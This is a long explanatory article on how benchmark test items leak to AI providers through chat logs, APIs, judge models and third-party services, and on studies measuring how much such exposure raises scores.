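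On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system was in public beta by 25 November. According to the article, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations, and the companies don't use them to train models or classifiers (the programs that flag dangerous requests).

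Anthropic still stores what most customers send to its best models, though the title of Willing's article could be read to mean that it has stopped. The 30-day minimum remains the default for all covered models, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list on 9 November. Zero data retention is a temporary option for eligible organizations, and only for their own internal business applications. AWS gives 31 December 2026 as the option's end date for Fable 5 and 5.1 on its cloud. A university group that tests Fable 5.2 should assume that Anthropic will store its test items for 30 days, unless the company has told it otherwise. Customers who qualify can still use older Claude models with zero data retention.

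OpenAI's offer also has exceptions. The company may exclude particular models from the offer for particular customers if it notifies them in writing first. It may then store their text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. If its classifiers flag text as a possible violation, OpenAI may also keep that text and have people read it to investigate or prevent severe risks.

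Tests of dangerous abilities have the best reasons for secrecy, but they are also the most likely to fall under the exceptions. A benchmark about breaking into computer systems consists of requests that look like misuse, so its items are more likely to be flagged than questions about algebra. A flag can lead to longer storage or human review, though neither amounts to permission to train on the items. In its consumer products, Anthropic may store flagged chats for up to two years.

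### When another company handles the prompt

The cases so far are ones where the tester deals directly with the company that made the model. Many testers go through other companies instead, and each additional company has its own terms.

Claude is also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a customer uses a covered model, the stored prompts stay with Amazon on Amazon Bedrock and with Google on Google Cloud. But Amazon also sells access through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data, so a paper that reports testing Claude "through AWS" doesn't show which company had the log. To use Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, a customer without a special arrangement must select a mode in which AWS stores prompts and outputs for human safety review, though it doesn't have to share them with Anthropic.

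Testing Anthropic's model through Google Cloud gives the test items to Google, which trains competing models. This isn't evidence that Google trains on the items, but a promise from Anthropic not to train on them isn't enough, so the tester also needs to check Google Cloud's terms.

The same coding tool can fall under different terms depending on how a researcher accesses it. Claude Code is covered by the consumer rules when the researcher signs in with a personal plan, which allow training if the user's setting permits it, and by the commercial rules when the researcher uses Anthropic's API. An organization can also volunteer its coding sessions through the program described in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. Anthropic stores those sessions for up to two years and may train on them, and the setting applies to every member of the organization. A programming benchmark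 could therefore enter Anthropic's training data from a commercial account even if the tester had no part in the decision to share sessions.

The maker of a coding tool may also train on the text users send through it, as Cursor does for Composer. A benchmark author who runs tasks through one needs to know what both the tool's maker and the model's provider may do with them.

A routing service, which passes each request to one of several providers, raises the same problem. The request is subject to both the router's terms and those of the provider that receives it. If the router picks the provider automatically, the tester may not know whose terms applied. If a service logs prompts and offers a preview model without naming its developer, the tester can't look up the developer's terms, and it would be unwise to send the model a private test item.

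Agents can pass test material to third parties on their own, because agent benchmarks often let the model call outside tools. OpenAI warns that data sent to a third-party service falls under that service's retention policy. If a model copies half of a test question into a request to an outside database, the database's operator receives that half, and zero data retention at OpenAI doesn't oblige the operator to delete it.

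### What a contract term can assure an outsider

Customers can try to enforce a commercial term against training, and the provider has strong reasons to honor it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its new safeguards, including some of the largest American banks, and many of them had objected to 30 days of storage even with a promise not to train on the data. A provider that secretly trained on such customers' data would risk losing them, and would gain little from a few hundred benchmark questions. If a group sends its benchmark items through a paid API with data sharing off, the items probably won't enter training by that route.

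Readers of a benchmark paper aren't party to the contract with the provider and can't see the account. When authors write that they used an API "which does not train on inputs", they are describing the provider's default. Readers can't tell from this whether the organization's owner had accepted free tokens, whether someone had pressed a feedback button, or whether a Gemini account had billing switched on. They have to rely on the authors, who may not know either.

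Providers' promises also differ in scope. Google promises not to use paid prompts to improve its products, and OpenAI's guide rules out using API data to "train or improve" its models. On its help page, Anthropic promises not to train models on commercial data, which is narrower if taken literally. Under that wording, an employee could study which questions customers' tests contain and commission experts to write similar ones. A later model could then learn to do well on those tests without any model training on the customers' text. Anthropic's full contracts may well forbid this, and there is no sign that the company does it, but a benchmark author can't rule it out by quoting a promise that covers only training.

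A term also covers only the copy of an item sent under it. For example, the group might send all 200 questions through a paid API under zero data retention, while a reviewer pastes three of them into a personal ChatGPT account to see how hard they are. OpenAI may train on those three without breaking any promise to the group.

Outsiders also can't check that the provider has complied. Storage under the customer's control helps somewhat, because the customer can log who opens the stored text and can delete it. But the provider still has to process the question, and that log can't prove that nobody made another copy during processing. The customer has to take the provider's word that nobody did, and readers of the paper have to trust both the customer and the provider.

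## How do test questions reach providers, and how many have?

A provider needs only one copy of a test question to train on it. Benchmark authors often send the first copies while still writing the questions, and other researchers may send more for years after publication.

### Writing the questions

Some test questions come from chatbots. In June 2025, two examiners in the German cities of Kiel and Göttingen couldn't find a list of common patient questions about oral health during treatment for head and neck cancer, so each of them asked both ChatGPT and Gemini for the ten most frequent questions. *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns* describes how the team then entered the resulting 40 questions into eight models through a web browser. ChatGPT and Gemini had each written half of the questions, so OpenAI and Google each had half of the test before the researchers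 did.

*WildBench* (2024) takes its tasks from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. To prevent contamination, the researchers never release the conversations it uses for evaluation. But people had already typed those tasks to one of OpenAI's models. Withholding them stops other companies from collecting them, but doesn't affect any copy that OpenAI kept.

People who write their own questions may ask a chatbot to tidy the wording or to check that only one answer choice is correct. A request to check the choices will often reveal the intended answer too. Authors have little reason to mention this in a paper, so how often it happens is unknown, but a large team could send many questions to providers even if each member rarely does this.

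Suppose 30 people contribute to a benchmark, and each has a 5% chance of pasting an item into a chat that the provider later uses for training. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one does is about 79%.

The leak would probably be small, though. On average, 1.5 of the 30 contributors would paste something. If each of the 30 had written ten items, and those who pasted anything pasted only one, the provider would train on about 1.5 of the 300 items. The group would probably be wrong to call its benchmark uncontaminated, but the scores would hardly change.

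The 79% figure also depends on contributors acting independently, but colleagues tend to share habits and instructions. In the extreme case, where either all 30 paste an item or none do, the chance of a leak is only 5%, but a leak would include items from every contributor.

### Keeping only the hard questions

Authors who want a difficult test often try each draft question on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this for *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 public questions and nearly 1,000 expert contributors.

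A contributor had to supply the question, its answer and a detailed explanation. Before accepting a submission, the project automatically sent the question to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions without images also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared the models' responses with the contributor's answer, so OpenAI also received the answer key. A question with a short exact answer passed if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

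The project logged over 70,000 attempts, or 28 for every question in the public benchmark. About 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers, who helped choose the final set. If each attempt sent one question to the whole panel, the three companies received at least 280,000 requests, not counting those to the judge.

Phan and colleagues also keep a private held-out set to check whether models have overfitted to the public questions. But the private questions went through the same screening, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had received them before the benchmark existed. The held-out set is better protected from a company like DeepSeek, whose models weren't used in the screening.

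This doesn't mean that any of the three companies trained on the questions. If the project used paid API accounts with data sharing off, the providers' default terms prohibited it. It is harder to be sure about the contributors' own accounts. The project offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, which gave people a good reason to try their questions on a chatbot before submitting them. If each of 1,000 contributors had even a 0.5% chance of pasting a question into a chat used for training, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 99%.

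Screening can also produce several versions of the same question. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. A provider may then hold drafts worded differently from the published question, which are harder to filter out of training data.

### Running and marking the test

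Before a full run, researchers usually try a few items to find instructions that the models follow properly. Balloccu and colleagues note that papers rarely report this stage, and suspect that some researchers still do it in a chat window, where trial and error is easy. So a group that truthfully reports running its benchmark through an API may already have pasted some of the items into a consumer product.

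The scored run sends out far more copies. If a group tests 20 models on 1,000 questions and runs the test four times to average out chance, it makes 80,000 requests (1,000 × 20 × 4), each containing a full question. If it runs eight of the models on its own computers, it still sends 48,000 requests to outside companies.

Many groups then use another model as a judge, because a program can't easily tell that "one half" and "0.5" are the same answer. Marking every response takes another 80,000 requests, each containing the question, the model's response and the correct answer. If there is only one judge, a single company receives every correct answer 80 times, even though the 20 models may come from half a dozen companies. For the main results of Humanity's Last Exam, the judge was OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt contained the correct answer and an instruction to explain why the response did or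 didn't match it.

Repetition matters if a provider trains on only a sample of its logs. If the provider picks 1% of them at random, a question it received once has a 1% chance of being picked, while a question it received 80 times has about a 55% chance of being picked at least once. Removing duplicates before sampling would undo much of this increase. The check for shared openings that OpenAI used when training InstructGPT might have removed nearly all the judge requests, because they begin with the same long instructions.

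An answer key can also reach a provider even when no model is used as a judge, because researchers often put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what they want. Balloccu and colleagues found that several studies had given ChatGPT test labels in this way, or had asked it to mark answers against a reference. They consider this the worst kind of leak.

### Debugging and reuse

If a model scores zero on a question it should find easy, the quickest way to investigate may be to paste the question, the response and the answer key into a chat window and ask what went wrong. This exposes only one item, but with its answer, and perhaps through a personal account that allows training. A coding agent can expose much more, because the provider receives whatever the agent reads. An agent asked to fix the marking script may open the file that contains all the questions and answers.

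A benchmark's authors can't control how other people use its questions once those people have them. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested ChatGPT on the German medical licensing exam. The researchers chose the three most recent exams, from October 2021 to October 2022, because they came after the model's knowledge cutoff. They got 937 questions from the learning platform Amboss, excluded 102, and submitted the other 835 through ChatGPT's own interface. When the model didn't settle on a single answer, they repeated the question up to four times. The dates were a good reason to think the exams were new to the versions tested in early 2023, but OpenAI could have used the submitted questions to train a later version.

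In May 2023, another group tested ChatGPT on 3,000 practice questions for the American medical licensing exam (*Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*). These also came from Amboss, with its permission. Neither group had written the questions it used. A benchmark author who shares a private test with colleagues takes a similar risk, because each colleague may send it to a different provider under different terms.

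### The count of 4.7 million samples

Balloccu and colleagues tried to measure how much test data had reached OpenAI in this way during ChatGPT's first year. They found 255 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023, of which 212 were relevant. The others were opinion pieces that barely tested ChatGPT or contained no evaluation. In 90 of the relevant papers (42%), researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what they typed.

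These 90 papers had used 4,714,753 samples from 263 datasets. Balloccu and colleagues sorted the datasets by how much of the dataset, or of the portion under study, the researchers had entered:

| Share entered | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 66 |
| 5–50% | 47 |
| 50–95% | 10 |
| Over 95% | 142 |

More than half of the datasets had reached OpenAI almost in full. The rows add up to 265 rather than 263, but the difference is too small to matter.

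Most of the leaks happened before OpenAI released an API for ChatGPT on 1 March 2023. Until then, researchers who wanted to test ChatGPT had little choice but to use the website. Use of the website fell rapidly afterward but continued until September. Some researchers cited cost as a reason for using the website, which was free.

The total of 4.7 million is a rough estimate based on several assumptions. Balloccu and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's policy that the company could train on the data. They didn't observe any training, and they left the effect on scores to future work. They found no evidence that any of the researchers had opted out, but a researcher who did might not have reported it.

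Balloccu and colleagues also assumed that a study had used a whole dataset unless its authors mentioned taking a sample. This could inflate the total considerably, because entering whole datasets by hand would have been very slow. In January 2023, Aiyappa, An and colleagues could send ChatGPT only about 40 queries an hour (*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, 2023). At that rate, one account would have needed more than 13 years to enter 4.7 million samples one by one. Balloccu and colleagues respond that programmers had quickly written unofficial tools to automate the website, and that many of the papers mention using them.

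Not all of the samples were test questions. Balloccu and colleagues identified only 5.6% of them, roughly 264,000, as coming from test or development portions of datasets, and another 0.6% as coming from training portions. The remaining 93.8% came from datasets that they treated as a whole, either because the dataset had no separate test portion or because the paper that used it didn't specify which portion. Some of these datasets consisted entirely of test questions, but others may have included many training examples.

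Other choices make the count too low. When several papers had used the same dataset, Balloccu and colleagues counted only the largest leak, although adding the leaks together gave almost the same total. They couldn't count unpublished experiments. They also left out studies that used the API, although those studies sent test items to OpenAI, whose terms before March 2023 allowed it to train on them.

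The cases most relevant to a new benchmark are the datasets that researchers had made themselves, often exams in fields such as medicine, physics or law. Some of these researchers never published their questions, so OpenAI may have been the only other organization with a copy. The chat window may also have been the only way for those questions to enter the training data. A leak through chat might have added little for an older public benchmark, which could have entered the training data through the web anyway.

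### Did ChatGPT improve on the exposed tests?

According to Balloccu and colleagues, Aiyappa and colleagues showed that ChatGPT improved on benchmarks after exposure to them. The benchmarks, SemEval 2016 Task 6 and P-Stance, are sets of tweets that test stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for or against something. Another group published a study of ChatGPT's performance on them in December 2022, and Aiyappa and colleagues ran the same tests on later versions of ChatGPT, using the same prompts.

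The table gives the results on SemEval as macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The first column of scores comes from the earlier study.

| Subject of the tweets | First version | 30 January 2023 | 13 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 78.0 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Feminist movement | 72.6 | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| Legalization of abortion | 59.3 | 68.3 | 61.7 |

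By 30 January, the average had risen by nearly nine points. We would expect this if OpenAI had trained on the first group's queries, but the rise is weak evidence of such training. By 13 February, most of the gain had disappeared, and the score on the feminist movement was slightly below where it had started. On P-Stance, which the earlier study had also exposed, the February version scored only 0.26 points higher than the first version. Aiyappa and colleagues couldn't test the January version on P-Stance because OpenAI had already withdrawn it.

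The researchers also changed how they collected answers. In January, they typed in 860 tweets by hand, many in the same chat, so earlier tweets could have influenced later answers. In February, they used a program that opened a new chat for each tweet. They never repeated a query to measure how much scores varied by chance, and they had no comparable unexposed test to show how much ChatGPT had improved in general.

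Aiyappa and colleagues also had no evidence that anyone had given OpenAI the correct labels. Unlabeled text can still help a model with a task, but a leak of both questions and answers would more simply explain a large gain. They acknowledge that their results neither prove nor disprove a leak. They mainly wanted to show that outsiders couldn't rule one out, and their study supports that more modest claim. They also sent OpenAI the same test items again when they ran the study.

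### Test items in real chat logs

There is much better evidence that people paste test questions into chats. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, compared several public datasets with the benchmarks its authors planned to use. One dataset was LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations between people and various models.

The authors compared test items only with what users had typed, so a model's answer couldn't cause a match. They counted a log entry as containing a test item if shared eight-word runs covered more than half of the item, which is almost the same rule the cybersecurity filter described earlier used.

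| Benchmark | What it tests | Share found in LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 8.9% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 10.3% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 17.7% |
| AGIEval English | Questions from human exams | 18.7% |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests | 46.5% |
| Do-Anything-Now | Resistance to "jailbreak" prompts | 90.3% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so 17.7% is about 29 of them. A user is unlikely to have written so much matching text by coincidence, although the rule also catches mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers.

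The highest figure, for jailbreak prompts, is probably the least worrying. These prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules, circulate widely online, and users and benchmark authors may have copied them from the same places. Students could likewise have pasted in exam questions that later became part of a benchmark. Why someone typed a question doesn't matter for contamination, but these matches don't show how many came from researchers running tests.

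Overlap also varies a lot between logs. Only two benchmarks had more than 5% of their items in WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, and both were collections of jailbreak prompts. (*Tulu 3* lists only overlaps above 5%, so smaller ones may exist.) *VisionArena* (2024) compared embeddings to look for benchmark items in its collection of conversations about images. It found matches for only 0.4% of MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and 1.3% of MMMU Pro, a harder version, and none for two other benchmarks. The collection is smaller than LMSYS-Chat-1M and the matching method is different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

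*Tulu 3* later used 100,000 WildChat prompts for training, after removing prompts that matched its safety tests. It left out LMSYS-Chat-1M. A question typed to one company's model can therefore end up in another developer's training data if someone publishes the logs. *Tulu 3*'s check, like the filters described earlier, couldn't have found a private test.

### Later evidence

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much test traffic providers receive from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site has to send each prompt to both models, so the companies running the models can collect it.

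Singh and colleagues examined data on two million of these contests and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the prompts and Google 19.2%, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models combined. They based the estimates on how often each company's models took part, which doesn't show what the companies stored. But one dataset in the study consists of prompts Cohere collected through its own API, so at least one provider kept some of the text it received. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere has an interest in showing that its larger rivals get more data because it competes with them on the leaderboard.

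This count differs in kind from the one by Balloccu and colleagues. Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to protect, and companies take part knowing that they will see the prompts. The 90 papers mostly reused existing benchmarks, and the researchers may not have realized that they were giving OpenAI material it could train on.

Researchers were still testing chatbots through consumer websites in 2026. For *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, they manually entered questions about shingles into five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Using the websites made sense because they wanted to know what an ordinary user would be told. Exposing common patient questions does little harm, but it would be much riskier to enter a secret exam this way.

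Researchers who use these websites can at least record the settings. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* covers five chatbots' answers to questions about a bladder condition, collected between 1 and 15 June 2026. The researchers listed each chatbot's mode, web address, subscription status, language and memory setting, but not whether the provider could train on the chats.

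## How much can such exposure raise a score?

Most prompts in a log don't include the correct answer. The scored run usually sends only the question, though requests to a judge model and some debugging sessions also include the answer. A skeptic could reasonably object that training on a question alone, however many times, doesn't teach the model the answer.

A provider can use a question for training even without its answer. It can train on the question as plain text, which may make the model better at similar text. It can have contractors or a stronger model supply the missing answer. Or it can use reinforcement learning that treats the model's most common answer as correct.

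### Training on the text alone

Before chatbots, researchers commonly continued a model's pre-training on unlabeled text from the task they cared about. *Don't Stop Pretraining?* (Shi and Lipani, 2023) tested whether this helped on 16 language tasks. Its main model, RoBERTa-Large, has 355 million parameters (adjustable weights), tiny by current standards. Shi and Lipani hid words in each task's texts, trained the model to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it on labeled examples.

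With standard fine-tuning on few labeled examples, the extra text raised accuracy on film reviews from 76.3% to 86.1%, but lowered it from 46.2% to 36.0% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

Shi and Lipani then had one model guess the missing labels, added each guess and a task template to the text, and trained a second model on the result. This helped much more consistently than training on the plain text. In the best case, on matching questions to sentences that answer them, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, whereas training on the plain text had lowered it to 55.0%.

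A log of a benchmark run resembles this second kind of text because it contains the instructions, the question and a model's guess. But Shi and Lipani took their unlabeled texts from the tasks' training sets and fine-tuned on true labels afterward. Their experiment shows that unlabeled examples can help a model learn a task, which is different from learning the answers to particular test items.

### When someone adds the answers

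Contractors wrote answers to 1,430 customer prompts for InstructGPT, and a provider could now have a stronger model write such answers instead. If the stronger model gets 80% of a test's questions right, and a weaker model memorizes all of the stronger model's answers, the weaker model will score 80% on the test regardless of its ability.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, measured a case close to the worst. They continued training four small models on whole benchmarks, including the test questions, the answers and the prompts used for testing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters rose from 43.0% to 96.3%. Microsoft's phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, rose from 42.9% to 75.1%, higher than an uncontaminated LLaMA model fifty times its size.

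The same treatment helped much less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a worked solution. LLaMA-2's score rose from 13.0% to 37.6%, but phi-1.5's fell from 28.5% to 22.8% even though it had trained on the test. Remembering which option is correct seems far easier than reproducing a chain of reasoning.

### A vote in place of the answer key

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without any answers. The method is easy to follow with the earlier question about a farmer who sells 12 crates at 9 dollars each and pays 15 dollars for the stall.

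1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness. Zuo and colleagues used 64 attempts, but eight will do here. Suppose four attempts give 93 dollars, two give 108 because they forget the stall, one gives 123 because it adds the cost, and one gives 105 through a slip in the multiplication.
2. A program counts the answers. The most common is 93, so 93 becomes the provisional key.
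3. Each attempt that gave 93 gets a reward of 1, and each of the others gets 0. The average reward is 0.5.
4. The training algorithm makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The model answers again, perhaps giving 93 in five attempts out of eight, and the cycle repeats.

The model started with a 50% chance of answering this question correctly on a single attempt. Training it on the answer that won the vote pushes that chance toward 100%, even though nobody gave it the correct answer.

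The vote can also do harm. Suppose three of the eight attempts had given 108, two had given the correct answer, 93, and the other three had each given something different. The provisional key would be 108, and training would push the model's chance of answering correctly from 25% toward zero.

If every question followed this pattern, the final score would equal the share of questions on which the original model's most common answer was correct. Zuo and colleagues expected this to be the upper limit, but their models exceeded it, in one case by more than 20 points. They attribute this to the repeated voting, because a model that improves on some questions produces more accurate votes on others.

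The rewards were also more accurate than the votes. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 questions, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most attempts were wrong in different ways, so they correctly received zero even when the provisional key was wrong too. The 92% figure somewhat overstates how useful the rewards are. When the key is wrong, only wrong attempts earn a reward, so training can't directly teach the right answer to that question.

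The table shows scores before and after training on each benchmark's questions. Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
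| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | Not given |

Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the vote raised its MATH-500 score nearly as much as training it on the true answers. This is evidence against the idea that a leaked question is harmless as long as the answer key stays secret. But the size of these gains was soon disputed.

### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three-quarters as large a gain, which suggests that much of the improvement from rewarding correct answers had little to do with the answers.

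One explanation is that the training helped the model recall answers it had already memorized. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model came out.

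Random rewards could revive a memory because they strengthen whatever the model was already confident about. The training algorithm limits how far an update can move a word's probability, for example to within 20% of its old value. When rewards are random, the net effect is to push a probability back if it strays outside the limits. If a word has a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the pushes up and down tend to cancel. If it has a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains.

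Shao and colleagues also point to this bias, but they think it strengthens a useful way of reasoning learned in pre-training, which for Qwen was reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu and colleagues think it strengthens memorized answers. To distinguish between the two explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, trained the model on 700 of them and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave no reliable gain.

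Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation, which goes too far. The experiment changed more than the model's familiarity with the questions, because long arithmetic expressions are quite unlike competition problems and the researchers also had to replace the all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit. It is still good evidence that random rewards don't help on every kind of mathematics.

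Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards using training problems that its authors believe Qwen had never seen, but this doesn't show whether Qwen had seen the test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random-reward training on strings of random tokens had different effects depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came first. The prompt alone can apparently bring out an ability the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open and adds that the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

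Part of the gains may also come from low starting scores. Wu and colleagues found that the base Qwen models did much worse when questions were wrapped in the official chat format, so a model tested this way can improve a lot just by getting used to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers and those in official releases or standardized tests. If a paper reports too low a starting score, its gain will look too big.

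The Qwen figures are therefore a poor guide to how much leaked questions could raise scores on a new benchmark. The Llama figures are a better guide, because random rewards raised Llama models' scores only a little and Llama showed little sign in the completion test of having memorized MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 from voting and 5.4 points on AIME 2024, or fewer than two questions out of 30.

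If the memorization account is right, though, logs containing only the questions could raise scores on older benchmarks. A model might have partly memorized the answers from public web pages, and later training on the questions alone could be enough for it to produce them.

### How many copies does it take?

An item that someone pasted into a chat once might appear once in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the number of copies matters. They pre-trained separate models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text with 0 to 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set. Each copy contained the set's 5,000 competition problems and their worked solutions.

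A single copy improved almost every model's word-by-word prediction of the solutions more than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate any amount of training on the clean text would have. That estimate relies on extending a fitted curve to infinity, so it deserves some caution.

The single copy barely changed the score, however. A model has to produce an entire correct solution to score a point, so predicting each word slightly better isn't enough. Scores stayed near the baseline up to 10 copies, then jumped to almost the maximum at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies of the test made up roughly 2% of its approximately 6.9 billion training tokens.

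Even then, the models had learned only the exact problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero. The memorized solutions were also easily disrupted, since raising the randomness of the models' word choices from none to a common setting cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can rise with far fewer copies. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the pre-training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They repeated some questions more often than others and left out 10,000. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three models answered correctly.

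| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the two larger models' scores by 15 points. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, but in their preliminary runs with single copies, the differences were usually only one or two points and within the margin of error.

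### What later training erases

A model can also forget contaminated questions as training continues. Bordt and colleagues showed their smallest model all its contaminated questions during one early stretch of training, then continued training on fresh text. After about 2.5 billion more tokens, a standard amount of training for a model of this size, it still did better on the questions it had seen. After five times that much, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

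They repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, an open model that had already been through much of its pre-training. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to its training data raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, the gain had fallen to about 2 points.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a follow-up with a similar design, confirms that models forget, but not always completely. The model still did statistically significantly better on questions it had seen 144 times, even after five times the standard amount of further training. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh text diluted the effect in their models.

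These results are reassuring about a test that enters early in pre-training, but much less so about logs, because providers tend to use chats in post-training, near the end. In the earlier timeline, model B's post-training included chats up to April and the group tested it in June, so the model may have seen little new text after those chats. Forgetting also depends on the later text being new. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Post-training datasets are small, and a provider may go through them several times. In *TTRL*, the models went through the AIME questions 80 times.

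Post-training can also make a model forget a test it saw in pre-training. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems. Models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test became better at predicting the test solutions, but those that had seen more than 10 became worse. The heavily contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test. The order of training stages therefore matters, and a question from a chat log could lose its effect if enough other training follows it.

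### From leaked items to the whole score

Usually only part of a test leaks. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) deliberately leaked part of a test set into a model's fine-tuning data for *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in research on language models and security. Leaking 20% of the test raised F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11. The increase was almost proportional to the share leaked.

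That is what simple arithmetic predicts. If the other items are unaffected, then:

inflation = share of items exposed × average gain on those items

If 30% of the items were exposed and the model gains 30 points on them, its overall score rises by 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. In the earlier example, memorizing 20 of 100 answers raised the score from 60 to 68 because the model gained 40 points on those items, and 0.2 × 40 = 8. In Evertz and colleagues' study, dividing the rise in F1 by the 20% share implies a gain of roughly 0.4 to 0.55 on the leaked items. This estimate is approximate because F1 isn't a plain average over items.

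The average gain must count exposed items that the provider never trained on as zero. Take the 40 items out of 200 that a researcher pasted into a chatbot in February. If the provider trained on all 40 and the model gained 15 points on them, as Llama did on MATH-500, the overall score would rise by 3 points. If the provider's sample included only four of the 40, the score would rise by 0.3 points. For comparison, a score of 60% on a 200-item test has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone.

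A model's accuracy without exposure also limits the gain. If it would get 95% of the exposed items right anyway, exposure can add at most 5 points to its score on those items, and at most 1.5 points to its overall score if they make up 30% of the test.

The formula leaves out any effect on the other items, and this is a real omission. After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark's questions, it also improved on the others. To include this, let *s* be the share exposed, *g* the gain on exposed items and *h* the gain on the rest:

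total rise = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

With *s* = 0.3, *g* = 30 and *h* = 5, the total is 9 + 3.5 = 12.5 points. Whether the extra 3.5 points count as inflation depends on what the model learned. They don't if it became better at mathematics, but they do if it only got used to this test's format and most frequent topics, because the score then overstates its mathematical ability.

### What user traffic is worth

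*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the experiment that comes closest to a direct test of user traffic's value. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model, using 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data. The rest was Cohere's usual fine-tuning data, and the runs were otherwise identical.
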